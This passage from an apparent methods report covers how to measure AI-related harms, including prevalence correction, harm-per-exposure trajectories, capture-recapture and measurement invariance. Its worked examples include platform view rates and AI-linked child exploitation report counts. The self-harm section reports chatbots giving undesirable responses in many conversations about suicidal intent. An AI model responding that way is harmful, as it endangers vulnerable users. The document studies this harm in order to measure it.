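YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the percentage of video views that go to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. YouTube samples views and sends the videos to reviewers. Google's *Transparency Report* puts the rate at 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024, a roughly eightfold fall that mostly happened in the first year. The rate also halved between the second and third quarters of 2021, from about 0.20% to 0.10%, but we can't tell from the figures alone whether viewing, policy or method changed.

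In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google commissioned, Barnett (2021) called the approach "thoroughly sensible". Barnett read company documents, interviewed data scientists and analysed illustrative summary data, so the review supports the method more than it supports any particular figure.

Both companies measure violations of their own rules, which are not the same as harm. Google warns that the rate will rise when its rules expand to cover a new type of content. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports, for example, that stricter gambling rules in early 2025 slightly raised the rate. Dropping a rule would lower the rate even if people kept watching the same videos.

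The denominator can change too. On 24 August, YouTube (2026) began counting a view from a video's first frame, including when the video plays automatically on the home page. Suppose YouTube had 100 million views under the old definition, 100,000 of them violative, and the new definition adds 50 million brief views, 25,000 of them violative. If YouTube applies the new definition to its violative view rate, the rate falls from 0.10% to 0.083% even though what people see hasn't changed.

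For generative AI, the omissions matter more than these shifts. Neither company's headline rates separate AI-generated content from the rest. YouTube's enforcement category for spam also includes scams, so excluding spam from the rate may also exclude deepfake scam videos. Views are also a crude measure of exposure. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* counts seven views if one person sees the same post every morning for a week, and counts a video as viewed even if the user doesn't watch it.

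Outsiders can measure prevalence using a single definition for every platform. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) did this for misinformation on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Its results were consistent with those of an earlier round, which Science Feedback takes as evidence that it is measuring lasting features of the platforms rather than noise. The agreement does make noise unlikely, but a bias present in both rounds would also produce it.

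### Correcting for labelling mistakes

When harm is rare, a small error rate on harmless items can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. Two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity, $\alpha$, is the share of harmful items that the reviewer or model labels harmful. Specificity, $\beta$, is the share of harmless items that it labels harmless. If the true rate is $\rho$, the apparent rate $\rho^*$ is the sum of the correct detections and the false alarms:

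$$\rho^* = \alpha\rho + (1-\beta)(1-\rho)$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in $\rho$ gives $\rho^* = \rho(\alpha+\beta-1) + (1-\beta)$, and therefore

$$\rho = \frac{\rho^* + \beta - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for classification errors in 1978, for use with medical screening tests. If a deepfake classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.996 flags 0.5% of views, the true rate is (0.005 + 0.996 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.996 − 1) = 0.11%, less than a quarter of the flagged rate. If engineers then raise the specificity to 0.997, the flagged rate falls to about 0.4%, even if the true rate and the sensitivity stay the same.

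| Per 100,000 views | Specificity 0.996 | Specificity 0.997 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views of real deepfakes | 112 | 112 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless views flagged | 400 | 300 |
| Apparent rate | 0.50% | 0.40% |

The apparent rate falls by a fifth, as deepfake views did in the invented example, even though harm has not changed. The Instagram episode could have involved an even smaller shift, since a fall in specificity of about 0.035 percentage points would be enough to produce the measured increase in nudity if nothing else changed.

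The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a validation set of items whose true status is known. If that set contains 1,000 harmless items, uncertainty about specificity alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, twice the rate. With 100,000 harmless items, the standard error is 0.022 points, which is tolerable. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 points, largely because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

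The formula can return a negative rate. If the classifier with a specificity of 0.996 flagged only 0.3% of views, the corrected rate would be −0.11%. False positives alone should have led to about 0.4% of views being flagged, so either the specificity is wrong or chance played a large part. Edwards and colleagues point out that such results can be a sign that the validation data don't apply to the main study. This is a serious risk with deepfakes, since a classifier validated on last year's image generators may miss more of this year's output. If accuracy differs between groups, such as languages, the analyst also needs separate values for each. Human reviewers usually can't tell from an image whether the person in it consented.

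Published accuracy figures rarely provide the error rates needed for this correction. Meta reports enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, but its precision metric is the share of removed or restricted content that really broke the rules. The correction requires specificity, the share of harmless items that are labeled correctly. The two measures are very different when harm is rare. The classifier with a specificity of 0.996, for example, has a precision of only 20%. Meta's figures also describe enforcement decisions, whereas correcting prevalence would require the error rates of whoever labels the prevalence samples.

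### Harm per exposure for a whole technology

Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to estimate a rate from public sources, since no company can sample every chatbot conversation in a country. In their method, the analyst first defines the question by completing a fill-in sentence, then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods and grades the evidence for each estimate.

| Tier | Basis of the estimate |
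| --- | --- |
| 1 | An authoritative source that measures the quantity directly |
| 2 | A combination of partial sources and proxies |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | None: the analyst abstains |

An estimate goes to tier 4 if the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100 or if the experts can't agree. Overall confidence in a rate is that of its weaker estimate, so excellent crash records don't raise confidence in a crash rate if the number of journeys is a guess.

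If both estimates survive, the directions of exposure and of harm per exposure place the question on one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm per exposure rises | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falls | Mitigating | Receding |

The labels are useful because they call for different responses. Under "concentrating", for instance, fewer people face the danger, but it is worse for those who do, which suggests protecting a particular group. The labels don't measure how large the harm is, and the number of victims can grow even when the trajectory is "mitigating".

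### The self-harm estimates, step by step

For US users' conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the researchers found no tier 1 source, so they built a chain of tier 2 estimates:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, and about 18% were in the US.
2. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI platforms gives US users of all chatbots: about 34 million a week at the start and 243 million at the end.
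3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every chatbot in every month gives the 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. OpenAI's evaluations imply that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying gives the 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations.

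Exposure tripled and harm grew by a factor of 1.7, so harm per exposure fell by almost half and the trajectory is "mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues express uncertainty by treating each estimate as the middle of a range. They judge that the harm estimate could be off by a factor of two either way and the exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They draw random values from those ranges many times and classify each draw. Of the draws, 58.6% are mitigating, 31.6% are unclassifiable and 9.8% are escalating.

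On the published inputs, harm per exposure falls by more than the method's 5% tolerance in about 82% of the draws and rises by more than that in about 14%. When the draws disagree about direction, the method cautiously moves weight to "unclassifiable", which reduces the 82% to 58.6%. The 58.6% is therefore not the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation.

The draws also treat harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. An error in the number of users affects both and cancels when harm is divided by exposure. The estimated fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes entirely from the last step, OpenAI's evaluations of its own models. The user numbers affect only the totals and the weight given to each month.

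The assumption to test is therefore that one company's figures apply to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues put OpenAI's share of users at about 80% early in the period and 60% by the end. If other chatbots had 40% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and didn't improve at all, there would have been about 5.3 million harmful conversations that year instead of 4 million. The rate would have been 44% instead of 33%, still well below the 60% estimated for 2024. The combined rate would have stayed at 60% only if other chatbots had responded badly in every relevant conversation. The finding that the rate fell is therefore fairly robust, if 60% is a fair estimate for all chatbots in 2024.

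The levels are much less reliable. OpenAI evaluated its models on "challenging" conversations, and the failure rate in ordinary ones is probably lower. Its data also doesn't show how character-based companion apps respond. Those apps are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases. A national rate could improve while the rate for teenagers on companion apps got worse.

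Annual totals also hide a decline during 2025. On the researchers' own inputs, there were about 51,000 relevant conversations a week in January 2024, of which 31,000 were harmful. In December 2025 there were about 365,000 a week, of which 29,000 were harmful. The annual total of harmful conversations rose by two thirds, but the weekly number was slightly lower at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2024. It had climbed with the number of users until the summer of 2025, then dropped as OpenAI's newer models replaced older ones. An analyst with only the annual figures would report growing harm at a time when the estimates imply that it was shrinking.

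### Why deepfake scams and cyberattacks came out unclassifiable

For deepfake investment scams, the question was how many of the US residents exposed to them lose money each year. Complaints to the FBI about all kinds of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and 2025 was the first year the FBI's report had a section on AI. Many victims may not know a scammer used AI. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 also suggest that only about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation.

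Exposure, the denominator, was the bigger obstacle. It should count the scam attempts that reach people, including those they ignore, but nobody records that number. Security companies report fourfold to fourteenfold increases, but in different things, such as face-swap attacks and fraudulent calls to contact centres. The number of US adults online is well known, at around 249 million, but it barely changes and doesn't measure how many scams each of them sees. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that exposure grew faster than harm, which would make the trajectory "mitigating". They were right not to draw that conclusion, because it would rest on a guess about exposure.

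For cyberattacks on large financial firms, it was unclear even whether harm was rising or falling. Annual reports from the telecoms company Verizon recorded 117 data breaches at such firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were at organisations of unknown size, so the apparent fall among large firms may only reflect how firms were classified or which contributors supplied data. The sources also didn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Exposure was again unknown, since attackers don't announce their attempts and firms have little reason to publicise failed ones. Among large firms, 87% of recorded incidents in the first year and 96% in the second were breaches, which probably means that most unsuccessful attacks weren't recorded.

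Rates are easier to calculate for accidents. US regulators require companies to report driverless car crashes, and the industry publishes estimates of miles driven. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. This fall scored 91% mitigating under the method. Because the crash records were authoritative, the researchers allowed for an error of only 10% in harm, compared with a factor of two for the chatbots.

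### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

The overlap between two incomplete lists of incidents can indicate how many incidents both lists missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists mark some fish, release them and see how many of the next catch carry marks. An incident on the first list corresponds to a marked fish, and the second list corresponds to the next catch.

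Suppose one database contains 60 deepfake incidents and another contains 40, with 24 in both. The first database caught 24 of the second's 40, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all incidents, its 60 entries imply a total of 60 / 0.6 = 100. In general,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of incidents on both. The two databases together contain 76 different incidents, so the estimate is that 24 appear in neither.

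The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. AI incident databases probably violate this assumption, because they take most of their entries from the news and, as Mengesha and colleagues note, probably share many sources. Suppose there were 200 incidents and journalists covered 100 of them. Two databases that pick independently from the press coverage could contain 60 and 40 incidents, with 24 in common. The formula would then give 100, which is the number of incidents that reached the press and only half the true total. If both databases favoured the most prominent stories, the estimate would be too low even for the covered incidents.

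Matching errors bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If the databases describe the same event so differently that an analyst recognises only 16 of the 24 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 150. The two errors might cancel, but the analyst could not tell whether they had.

Small numbers also make the estimate unstable. For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases from 2025 in the AI Incident Database and, after removing duplicates and general articles, three in the OECD's monitor. If all three were also among the six, the estimated total would be six. With two in common it would be nine, with one it would be 18, and with none the formula would divide by zero. A second list from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as hospital or police records, would improve the estimate more than a third news database would.

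## Testing whether a signal keeps its meaning across platforms and time

Dividing a count by exposure corrects for a platform's size but not for its users' habits. If people report deepfakes more readily on one platform than on another, the first will have a higher rate even when the harm is equal. A signal has measurement invariance if the same level of harm produces the same expected signal on every platform and in every period compared. Survey researchers have tested for this property for decades, mostly to check whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in different countries.

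The psychometrician Meredith gave a stricter definition in 1993, which *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies to language models. Meredith's definition requires a signal's whole distribution, not just its average, to be the same in every group at any given level of the construct. In practice, researchers test a series of weaker conditions.

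### Four levels of invariance

The standard test extends the equation for reflective indicators to several groups, which here are platforms or quarters:

$$y_{pig} = \alpha_{pg} + \lambda_{pg}\eta_{ig} + \varepsilon_{pig}$$

Here $y_{pig}$ is signal $p$ for case $i$ in group $g$. A case could be one community on a platform, with $\eta$ as the level of deepfake circulation in it. Researchers call the baseline $\alpha$ the intercept and the strength of response $\lambda$ the loading. If platforms A and B have the same loading, the gap between their average signals is

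$$\bar{y}_B - \bar{y}_A = (\alpha_B - \alpha_A) + \lambda(\bar{\eta}_B - \bar{\eta}_A)$$

Only the last term is a difference in harm. The first is a difference in how the platforms record it.

*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig et al., 2023) describes four levels of invariance, each adding a condition to the one before.

| Level | What is the same in every group | What an analyst can compare |
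| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | Which signals respond to the construct | Nothing numerical |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the construct is associated with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Average levels, as with scalar invariance |

With metric invariance, for example, an analyst can test whether harm rises more steeply with the share of anonymous accounts on platform A than on platform B. Ranking the two platforms by harm requires scalar invariance. Without it, the analyst can still compare how much harm changed on each platform if the loadings are equal and each platform's intercept stays fixed over time, because subtracting one quarter's signal values from the next quarter's removes the intercept.

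Strict invariance matters more for comparing single cases, such as two posts with the same score on different platforms. Meredith considered it essential for comparing individuals, but *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that it isn't enough. Scores are noisy, so the best estimate of a post's harmfulness lies between its own score and the average for its platform. Suppose posts on platform B are one unit more harmful on average than posts on platform A, and harmfulness explains 70% of the variation in scores on each platform. A post from B is then expected to be 0.3 units more harmful than a post from A with the same score.

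### How the test works

The analyst first fits the configural model, in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts. The analyst then constrains the loadings to be equal across groups, and after that the intercepts as well. If the fit gets much worse at either step, the data don't support that level of invariance.

Researchers used to judge the loss of fit with a chi-square test. In large samples, this test rejects invariance over trivial differences, and a platform can have millions of records. Many researchers now use the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the model's misfit with that of a model in which the signals are unrelated. A CFI of 1 is the best possible, and a common rule accepts the stricter model if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01. If the CFI were 0.97 for the configural model, 0.965 with equal loadings and 0.91 with equal intercepts as well, the data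 would support metric invariance but not scalar invariance, so the analyst shouldn't compare average harm.

The cut-off is only a convention. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a dental questionnaire, uses the same rule alongside two others and notes that there is no consensus on the best index or threshold. In psychology, *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) found that tests reported with indices like the CFI tended to reach higher levels of invariance, which may be partly because such indices are easier to satisfy than chi-square. The CFI also describes the fit of the whole model, so one badly shifted signal can go unnoticed among many stable ones. A fall of 0.01 also doesn't measure how wrong a comparison of harm would be.

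Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, objects that researchers often start from a configural model they never tested properly, so the later steps compare one doubtful model with another. The deepfake example has an extreme form of this problem because it has only three plausible reflective indicators (views, shares and user reports). With three signals and one construct, the configural model has as many unknowns as the data have averages, variances and covariances. It will therefore nearly always fit perfectly, and the analyst needs a fourth signal to test it.

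### When only some signals shift

Full invariance is rare even in surveys carefully designed to make the questions comparable. A common fallback is partial invariance, in which at least two signals keep the same loadings and intercepts while the others may change. Leitgöb and colleagues cite studies that found partial invariance insufficient, but also a later, detailed simulation in which it worked well under various conditions.

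In the deepfake example, views and shares fell by a fifth while user reports doubled. An analyst could assume that a given amount of harm still produces as many views and shares as before, and conclude that harm fell by a fifth and the reporting rate rose to 2.5 times its earlier level. The same three ratios would also fit if harm had doubled and a given amount of harm now produced only 40% as many views and shares.

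Asparouhov and Muthén's alignment method chooses between such explanations automatically. It starts from the configural model and searches for the harm levels that leave most intercepts and loadings nearly equal, while allowing a few large differences. A simplified version computes a total for each possible change in harm by taking the logarithm of the shift that each signal would need, ignoring its sign, and adding up the square roots.

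| Assumed change in harm | Shift needed in views | Shift needed in shares | Shift needed in reports | Total penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 times | None | None | 2.5 times | 0.96 |
| 1.09 times | 0.74 times | 0.74 times | 1.84 times | 1.89 |
| 2 times | 0.4 times | 0.4 times | None | 1.91 |

The square root gives one large shift a smaller penalty than several moderate ones, so the method selects the first row. The middle row is the geometric mean of the three ratios, which spreads the disagreement across all the signals.

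This answer depends on which signals the platform happened to count. If it had counted app reports and website reports separately and had not counted shares, two of the three signals would have doubled, and alignment would have indicated that harm had doubled. Even the original majority is weak evidence, because views and shares overlap.

*Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) reports that Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested that groups would usually remain comparable with up to 20% non-invariance, and later accepted higher percentages. A Bayesian alternative lets every intercept and loading differ slightly between groups. It works well when there are many small differences that cancel out, but it would handle a tripled reporting rate badly, because it pulls large deviations towards the average and distorts the estimates for stable signals.

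Partial invariance is also a weaker basis for ranking more than two platforms, because the ranking may combine comparisons based on different evidence. For example, platforms A and B might be compared on views and shares, but A and C on views and reports.

### The same model for counts

The standard model assumes continuous scores with normally distributed errors, which suits survey answers better than counts of reports. For counts, an analyst can model the logarithm of the expected number instead:

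$$\log E[y_{pgt}] = \log N_{gt} + \alpha_{pgt} + \lambda_p\eta_{gt}$$

$N_{gt}$ is exposure on platform $g$ in period $t$, such as total content views. It enters as an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at one, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected count. Each signal has its own intercept for every platform and period. A viral post can attract hundreds of reports at once, so the counts will vary more than a simple Poisson model allows. A negative binomial model is usually a better choice.

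If $\eta$ is the logarithm of prevalence and the loading is 1, the intercept for user reports is the logarithm of the reporting rate, and the equation is the earlier formula $E[R] = rV$ in logarithms. Suppose platforms A and B have equal harm, but users of B report it at three times the rate of users of A.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total content views | 1 billion | 1 billion |
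| Deepfake views | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per 10,000 deepfake views | 5 | 15 |
| User reports | 50 | 150 |
| Logarithm of reports per content view | −16.8 | −15.7 |
| Part due to harm, $\eta$ | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| Part due to reporting, $\alpha$ | −7.6 | −6.5 |

An index based on reports per content view would put platform B's harm at three times platform A's. Averaging the reports ratio of 3 with the views ratio of 1 would still put platform B's harm at twice platform A's. An analyst who has only the reports knows the totals of −16.8 and −15.7, but can't tell how much of either comes from harm and how much from reporting.

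The loading can also differ from 1. If users tire of reporting as deepfakes become common, $\lambda$ might be 0.5, and a fourfold rise in harm would then only double the reports. If this happened on one platform but not on another, even their trends would not be comparable.

### Why published totals can't support the test

Suppose five companies each publish three signals for six quarters. That gives 90 totals, but the count model has 90 intercepts and 30 harm levels to estimate. The analyst can estimate the model only by assuming that some intercepts are equal, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

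The weakest useful assumption is that each company's intercepts stay constant over the six quarters. With loadings of 1, each company has 18 totals and nine unknowns (three intercepts and six harm levels). This is enough to estimate how harm changed within a company and to check roughly whether its signals moved together. It isn't enough to compare harm levels between companies, because adding a constant to all of a company's harm levels and subtracting it from its intercepts leaves the fit unchanged.

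The test would not detect a shift that affects every signal equally, even with far more data. If a company narrows its definition of a sexualised deepfake, its counts of deepfake views, shares and reports may all fall by a third. The signals would still be consistent with one another, so the model's estimate of harm would fall even if harm had not. Adding more signals that use the same definition wouldn't reveal the error.

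Records for individual posts would solve some of these problems. With the views, shares, reports, language, date and type of image for each deepfake, an analyst would have thousands of cases instead of 30. One suitable method is the multiple indicators, multiple causes (MIMIC) model, which Leitgöb and colleagues describe as simpler and less demanding of data than the full multi-group test. It adds a direct effect of the group on each signal:

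$$y_{pi} = \alpha_p + \lambda_p\eta_i + \beta_p x_i + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

Here $x_i$ is 0 for posts on platform A and 1 for posts on platform B. If $\beta$ for reports isn't zero, posts with the same level of harm get different numbers of reports on the two platforms. The basic version assumes equal loadings, so a good fit doesn't show that they are equal. The analyst also needs some signals for which $\beta$ is zero.

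Post-level data would also let researchers compare report rates for the same image across platforms. If copies of a deepfake draw 15 reports per 10,000 views on platform B and 5 on platform A, crueller images on B can't explain the difference, though different captions or audiences could. Images that appear on both platforms may also not be typical of either.

### Using an anchor to find the shift

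An anchor is a measurement made by the same method everywhere and in every period, against which an analyst can check other signals. For deepfakes, it could be an estimate of prevalence from a labelled random sample of views, corrected for labelling errors. Because the anchor measures $\eta$ directly, the change in a signal's intercept is whatever remains of the signal's change after subtracting the anchor's:

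$$\Delta\hat{\alpha} = \Delta\log(y/N) - \Delta\hat{\eta}$$

In the two-quarter example, if total views stayed the same, the shift is log 2 − log 0.8 = 0.92, the natural log of the 2.5-fold rise in the reporting rate.

An anchor can reveal such a shift even when it is too imprecise to show a modest change in harm. Suppose each quarter's estimate has a margin of error of 21%, as in the better of the two stratified designs described earlier. The interval for the change in deepfake views would be a factor of about 0.6 to 1.1, so the analyst couldn't say whether harm had fallen. If reports are independent of one another, the interval for the change in the reporting rate would be a factor of about 1.8 to 3.4, so the analyst could say with some confidence that the meaning of reports had changed.

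The anchor has to stay independent of whatever changed.

| Change | Signals that may shift | What the anchor needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New report form | User reports | A sample that doesn't depend on reports |
| Broader policy | Removals, and views labelled under the new policy | Labels that follow the old definition |
| New classifier | Removals and automatic flags | Labels that don't come from either classifier |

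Dates help to show whether the new button or crueller images caused a shift. A new button should raise reports per sampled deepfake view as soon as users receive it, whereas the images would probably change more gradually. If reports of unrelated content, such as spam and illegal gambling, also jumped that week, the button is the more likely cause.

### Invariance tests on AI systems

Researchers have begun to run these tests on AI evaluations, where the groups are languages or kinds of test-taker. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave more than 100 language models of under 20 billion parameters two translated benchmarks, one of mathematical word problems in 11 languages and one of multiple-choice exam questions in seven. For each language, they used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors to align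 the difficulty scale with the English one. They then tested whether each remaining question was easier or harder in translation than expected from the anchors.

On average, 48.3% of the mathematical problems and 31.8% of the exam questions had shifted significantly in difficulty. For exam questions in Swahili, the figure was 69%. The average shift across both benchmarks was equivalent to a change of roughly 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. A question and its translation can therefore differ considerably in difficulty even if the benchmark as a whole ranks models in much the same order.

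Dhar and colleagues wanted to find individual questions that had shifted, so they set aside any change that made a whole language harder. A harm index has to detect that kind of change, because the most damaging change is one that raises or lowers a platform's whole series. An analyst who chose anchors from among the signals that moved together would miss it, so the anchor should come from outside the signals it is supposed to check.

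Tests of AI systems can have the same problem. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* shows that a human personality test lacks invariance when language models take it, so a model's score doesn't mean what a person's would. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a prompt meant to measure one model's uncertainty may measure another model's refusal policy. If an index includes safety test results, those results could change meaning whenever a company replaces its model.

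Wallach and colleagues treat evaluating generative AI as a social science measurement problem, because harmfulness, like ideology or democracy, is abstract and contested. They list seven kinds of evidence for validity, two of which are especially relevant here. Measurements should agree with validated measurements of the same concept and differ from measurements of other concepts. By this standard, deepfake reports should rise and fall more closely with sampled deepfake views than with spam reports. Such checks can show that a signal's meaning has changed even when there is too little data for a formal invariance test.

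Practitioners may not be looking for such changes. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who evaluate language model systems for harms such as stereotyping. When deciding whether to use a measurement tool, most did not consider reliability, which includes getting similar results over time. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common this is. The interviewers suspect that many tools had already failed on validity or relevance, so participants had no reason to consider reliability.

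### When the signals are components of harm

The tests above check for a common cause behind the signals, so they don't apply to formative indicators. Deepfake abuse and voice-clone fraud could be correlated in one country but not in another even if both were measured correctly, and a standard test would count this as a failure of invariance.

Diamantopoulos and Papadopoulos (2010), in *Assessing the cross-national invariance of formative measures*, noted that all existing approaches assumed reflective measures. They proposed types of invariance suited to formative models and a step-by-step procedure for testing them, and illustrated it with a three-country survey of how consumers see products from different countries. In a formative model, the obvious things to hold constant are the list of components and how much each contributes to the total. An analyst can estimate those contributions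 only if the data include consequences of the total as well as its components. Builders of harm indices rarely have such data and usually choose the weights themselves.

*Testing measurement invariance of composites using partial least squares* (Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt, 2016) offers a three-step procedure. The first step checks that the composite has the same make-up in each group. The second tests whether scores based on the different groups' weights correlate almost perfectly. A harm index that uses the same chosen weights everywhere passes this second step automatically, even if one platform's users report harm three times as readily. The third step compares the composite's means and variances between groups, and the result determines whether invariance is partial or full, according to the SmartPLS software documentation, *Measurement Invariance Assessment (MICOM)*. But differences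 in harm and differences in reporting can both make the means unequal, so this step can't separate them.

It is more useful to check each component of a harm total separately. Suppose victims report 5% of their fraud losses in one country and 15% in another. If both countries recorded equal losses, real losses would be three times as high in the first, and the index would not show the difference whatever weight it gave to fraud. Police complaints, bank records and victim surveys are all plausible reflective indicators of fraud losses, so the ordinary tests can apply within that component even though they don't apply to the total.

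### Whether a failed test rules out comparison

Survey researchers disagree about how much these tests matter. The political scientists Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart challenged the use of such tests in work on an index of "self-expression values". Rudnev (2016) disagreed with them in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, but admitted to trying to test the same index across countries and finding so much non-invariance that the models never converged.

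Welzel, Inglehart and two colleagues developed the objection in *Non-invariance?*, which argues that tests often fail for arithmetic reasons. If a country's average is 9 on a ten-point scale, its people have little room to differ, and this alone changes how their answers to different questions correlate. *Against the Mainstream*, a later rejoinder by Welzel and colleagues, supports the claim with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration. Counts of harm have no upper limit, but they cannot fall below zero. A platform with very few deepfakes will have mostly zeros in its records, so its signals may correlate weakly even if each deepfake produces as many reports there as elsewhere.

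Welzel and colleagues also argue that errors in individual answers largely cancel out in national averages. This works for random errors, but users of platform B in the example report three times as readily however many reports there are, so a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong ratio.

Their alternative is to judge an index by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject several of their arguments as conceptually and statistically incorrect. Meuleman and colleagues point out that checking an index against outside variables already assumes that its values are comparable. For example, if users who readily complain to a platform are also readier to sue it, platforms with more user reports might face more lawsuits even without causing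 more harm. The correlation would then seem to confirm that reports measure harm.

Other critics accept the tests as useful but object to requiring a measure to pass them before it can be used. Robitzsch and Lüdtke, whom Bratt quotes, say that a statistical test can't replace the difficult work of showing that two measures are equivalent, though they consider the tests useful for understanding data quality. Funder and Gardiner call the "prohibitionist tone" of the debate unscientific and discouraging, and worry that researchers who collect data in several countries will fare worse than those who stay on their own campus. Harm measurement would have the same problem if it penalised a platform that publishes enough data to fail a test but not one that publishes nothing. Discarding every signal that behaves differently across platforms can also make an index worse. If images spread mainly through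 private sharing on one platform, shares will behave differently there because the harm itself spreads differently.

The critics' best evidence is Bratt's study of European Social Survey data from 546,954 people in 39 countries, which found that simple national averages of trust were practically indistinguishable from scores that allowed for non-invariance. The averages tended to understate uncertainty, though, and Bratt warns that whether they are suitable depends on the data. The survey's organisers try to ask the same questions in the same way everywhere, but each platform designs its own report button, rules and detectors. The dispute continues in *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025), which argues that invariance is rarely an appropriate requirement for comparative research in psychology.

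For a harm index, an estimate of how much a signal's meaning could shift is more informative than a pass-or-fail result. If users on one platform could be up to three times as likely to report harmful content as users on another, a twofold gap in reports per view doesn't show which platform has more harm, but a tenfold gap does.

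## How one count of AI-linked child exploitation reports changed its meaning

NCMEC, which runs the CyberTipline, has counted reports linked to generative AI since 2023. It received 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, including 485,000 in the first half of 2025. The count grew more than 300-fold in two years, but this doesn't show that AI-linked child exploitation grew that much. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, and almost none of those turned out to involve abuse material of any kind.

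### One checkbox, several meanings

The form that companies use to file reports has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC's technical documentation defines a tick as meaning that the company believes the file contains AI-generated content. But Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* reports that in practice companies tick it for new AI-generated abuse material, for text prompts requesting such material, for attempts to upload a known abuse image along with a prompt, and for known abuse images found in a model's training data. Companies can explain which they mean in a free-text box, but they don't have to.

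The last of these isn't misuse of AI. A company that screens its training data more carefully will file more reports, so this precaution can raise the count.

Before training its models, Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items, removed 1,098,047 possible matches for child abuse material and reported them. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376. The other 99.60% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those 1,093,671 reports. The false positives were at most about 0.11% of all the items scanned. Amazon had deliberately chosen a loose threshold, which makes sense for cleaning training data because wrongly discarding a harmless picture does little harm, but it makes the number of matches useless as a count of abuse images.

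### Who knew what, and when

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, that these reports would not contain enough information to act on. In February 2025, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn and other Stanford researchers that companies meant different things by the checkbox. The researchers also found, through interviews with 52 people summarised in Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that mainstream platforms did not systematically try to determine whether the material they reported was AI-generated. Frontline staff believed that little of this material was AI-generated.

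The count of 485,000 reports became public in July 2025 in a New York Times article, which Malaysia's The Star reprinted as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025). The Times reported that 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI, but did not say what Amazon's reports contained. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, a correction the next day explained that the total included attempts to create material as well as AI-generated material. The correction still misdescribed Amazon's reports, which made up 78% of the total. Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* described all 485,000 as reports of AI-generated material.

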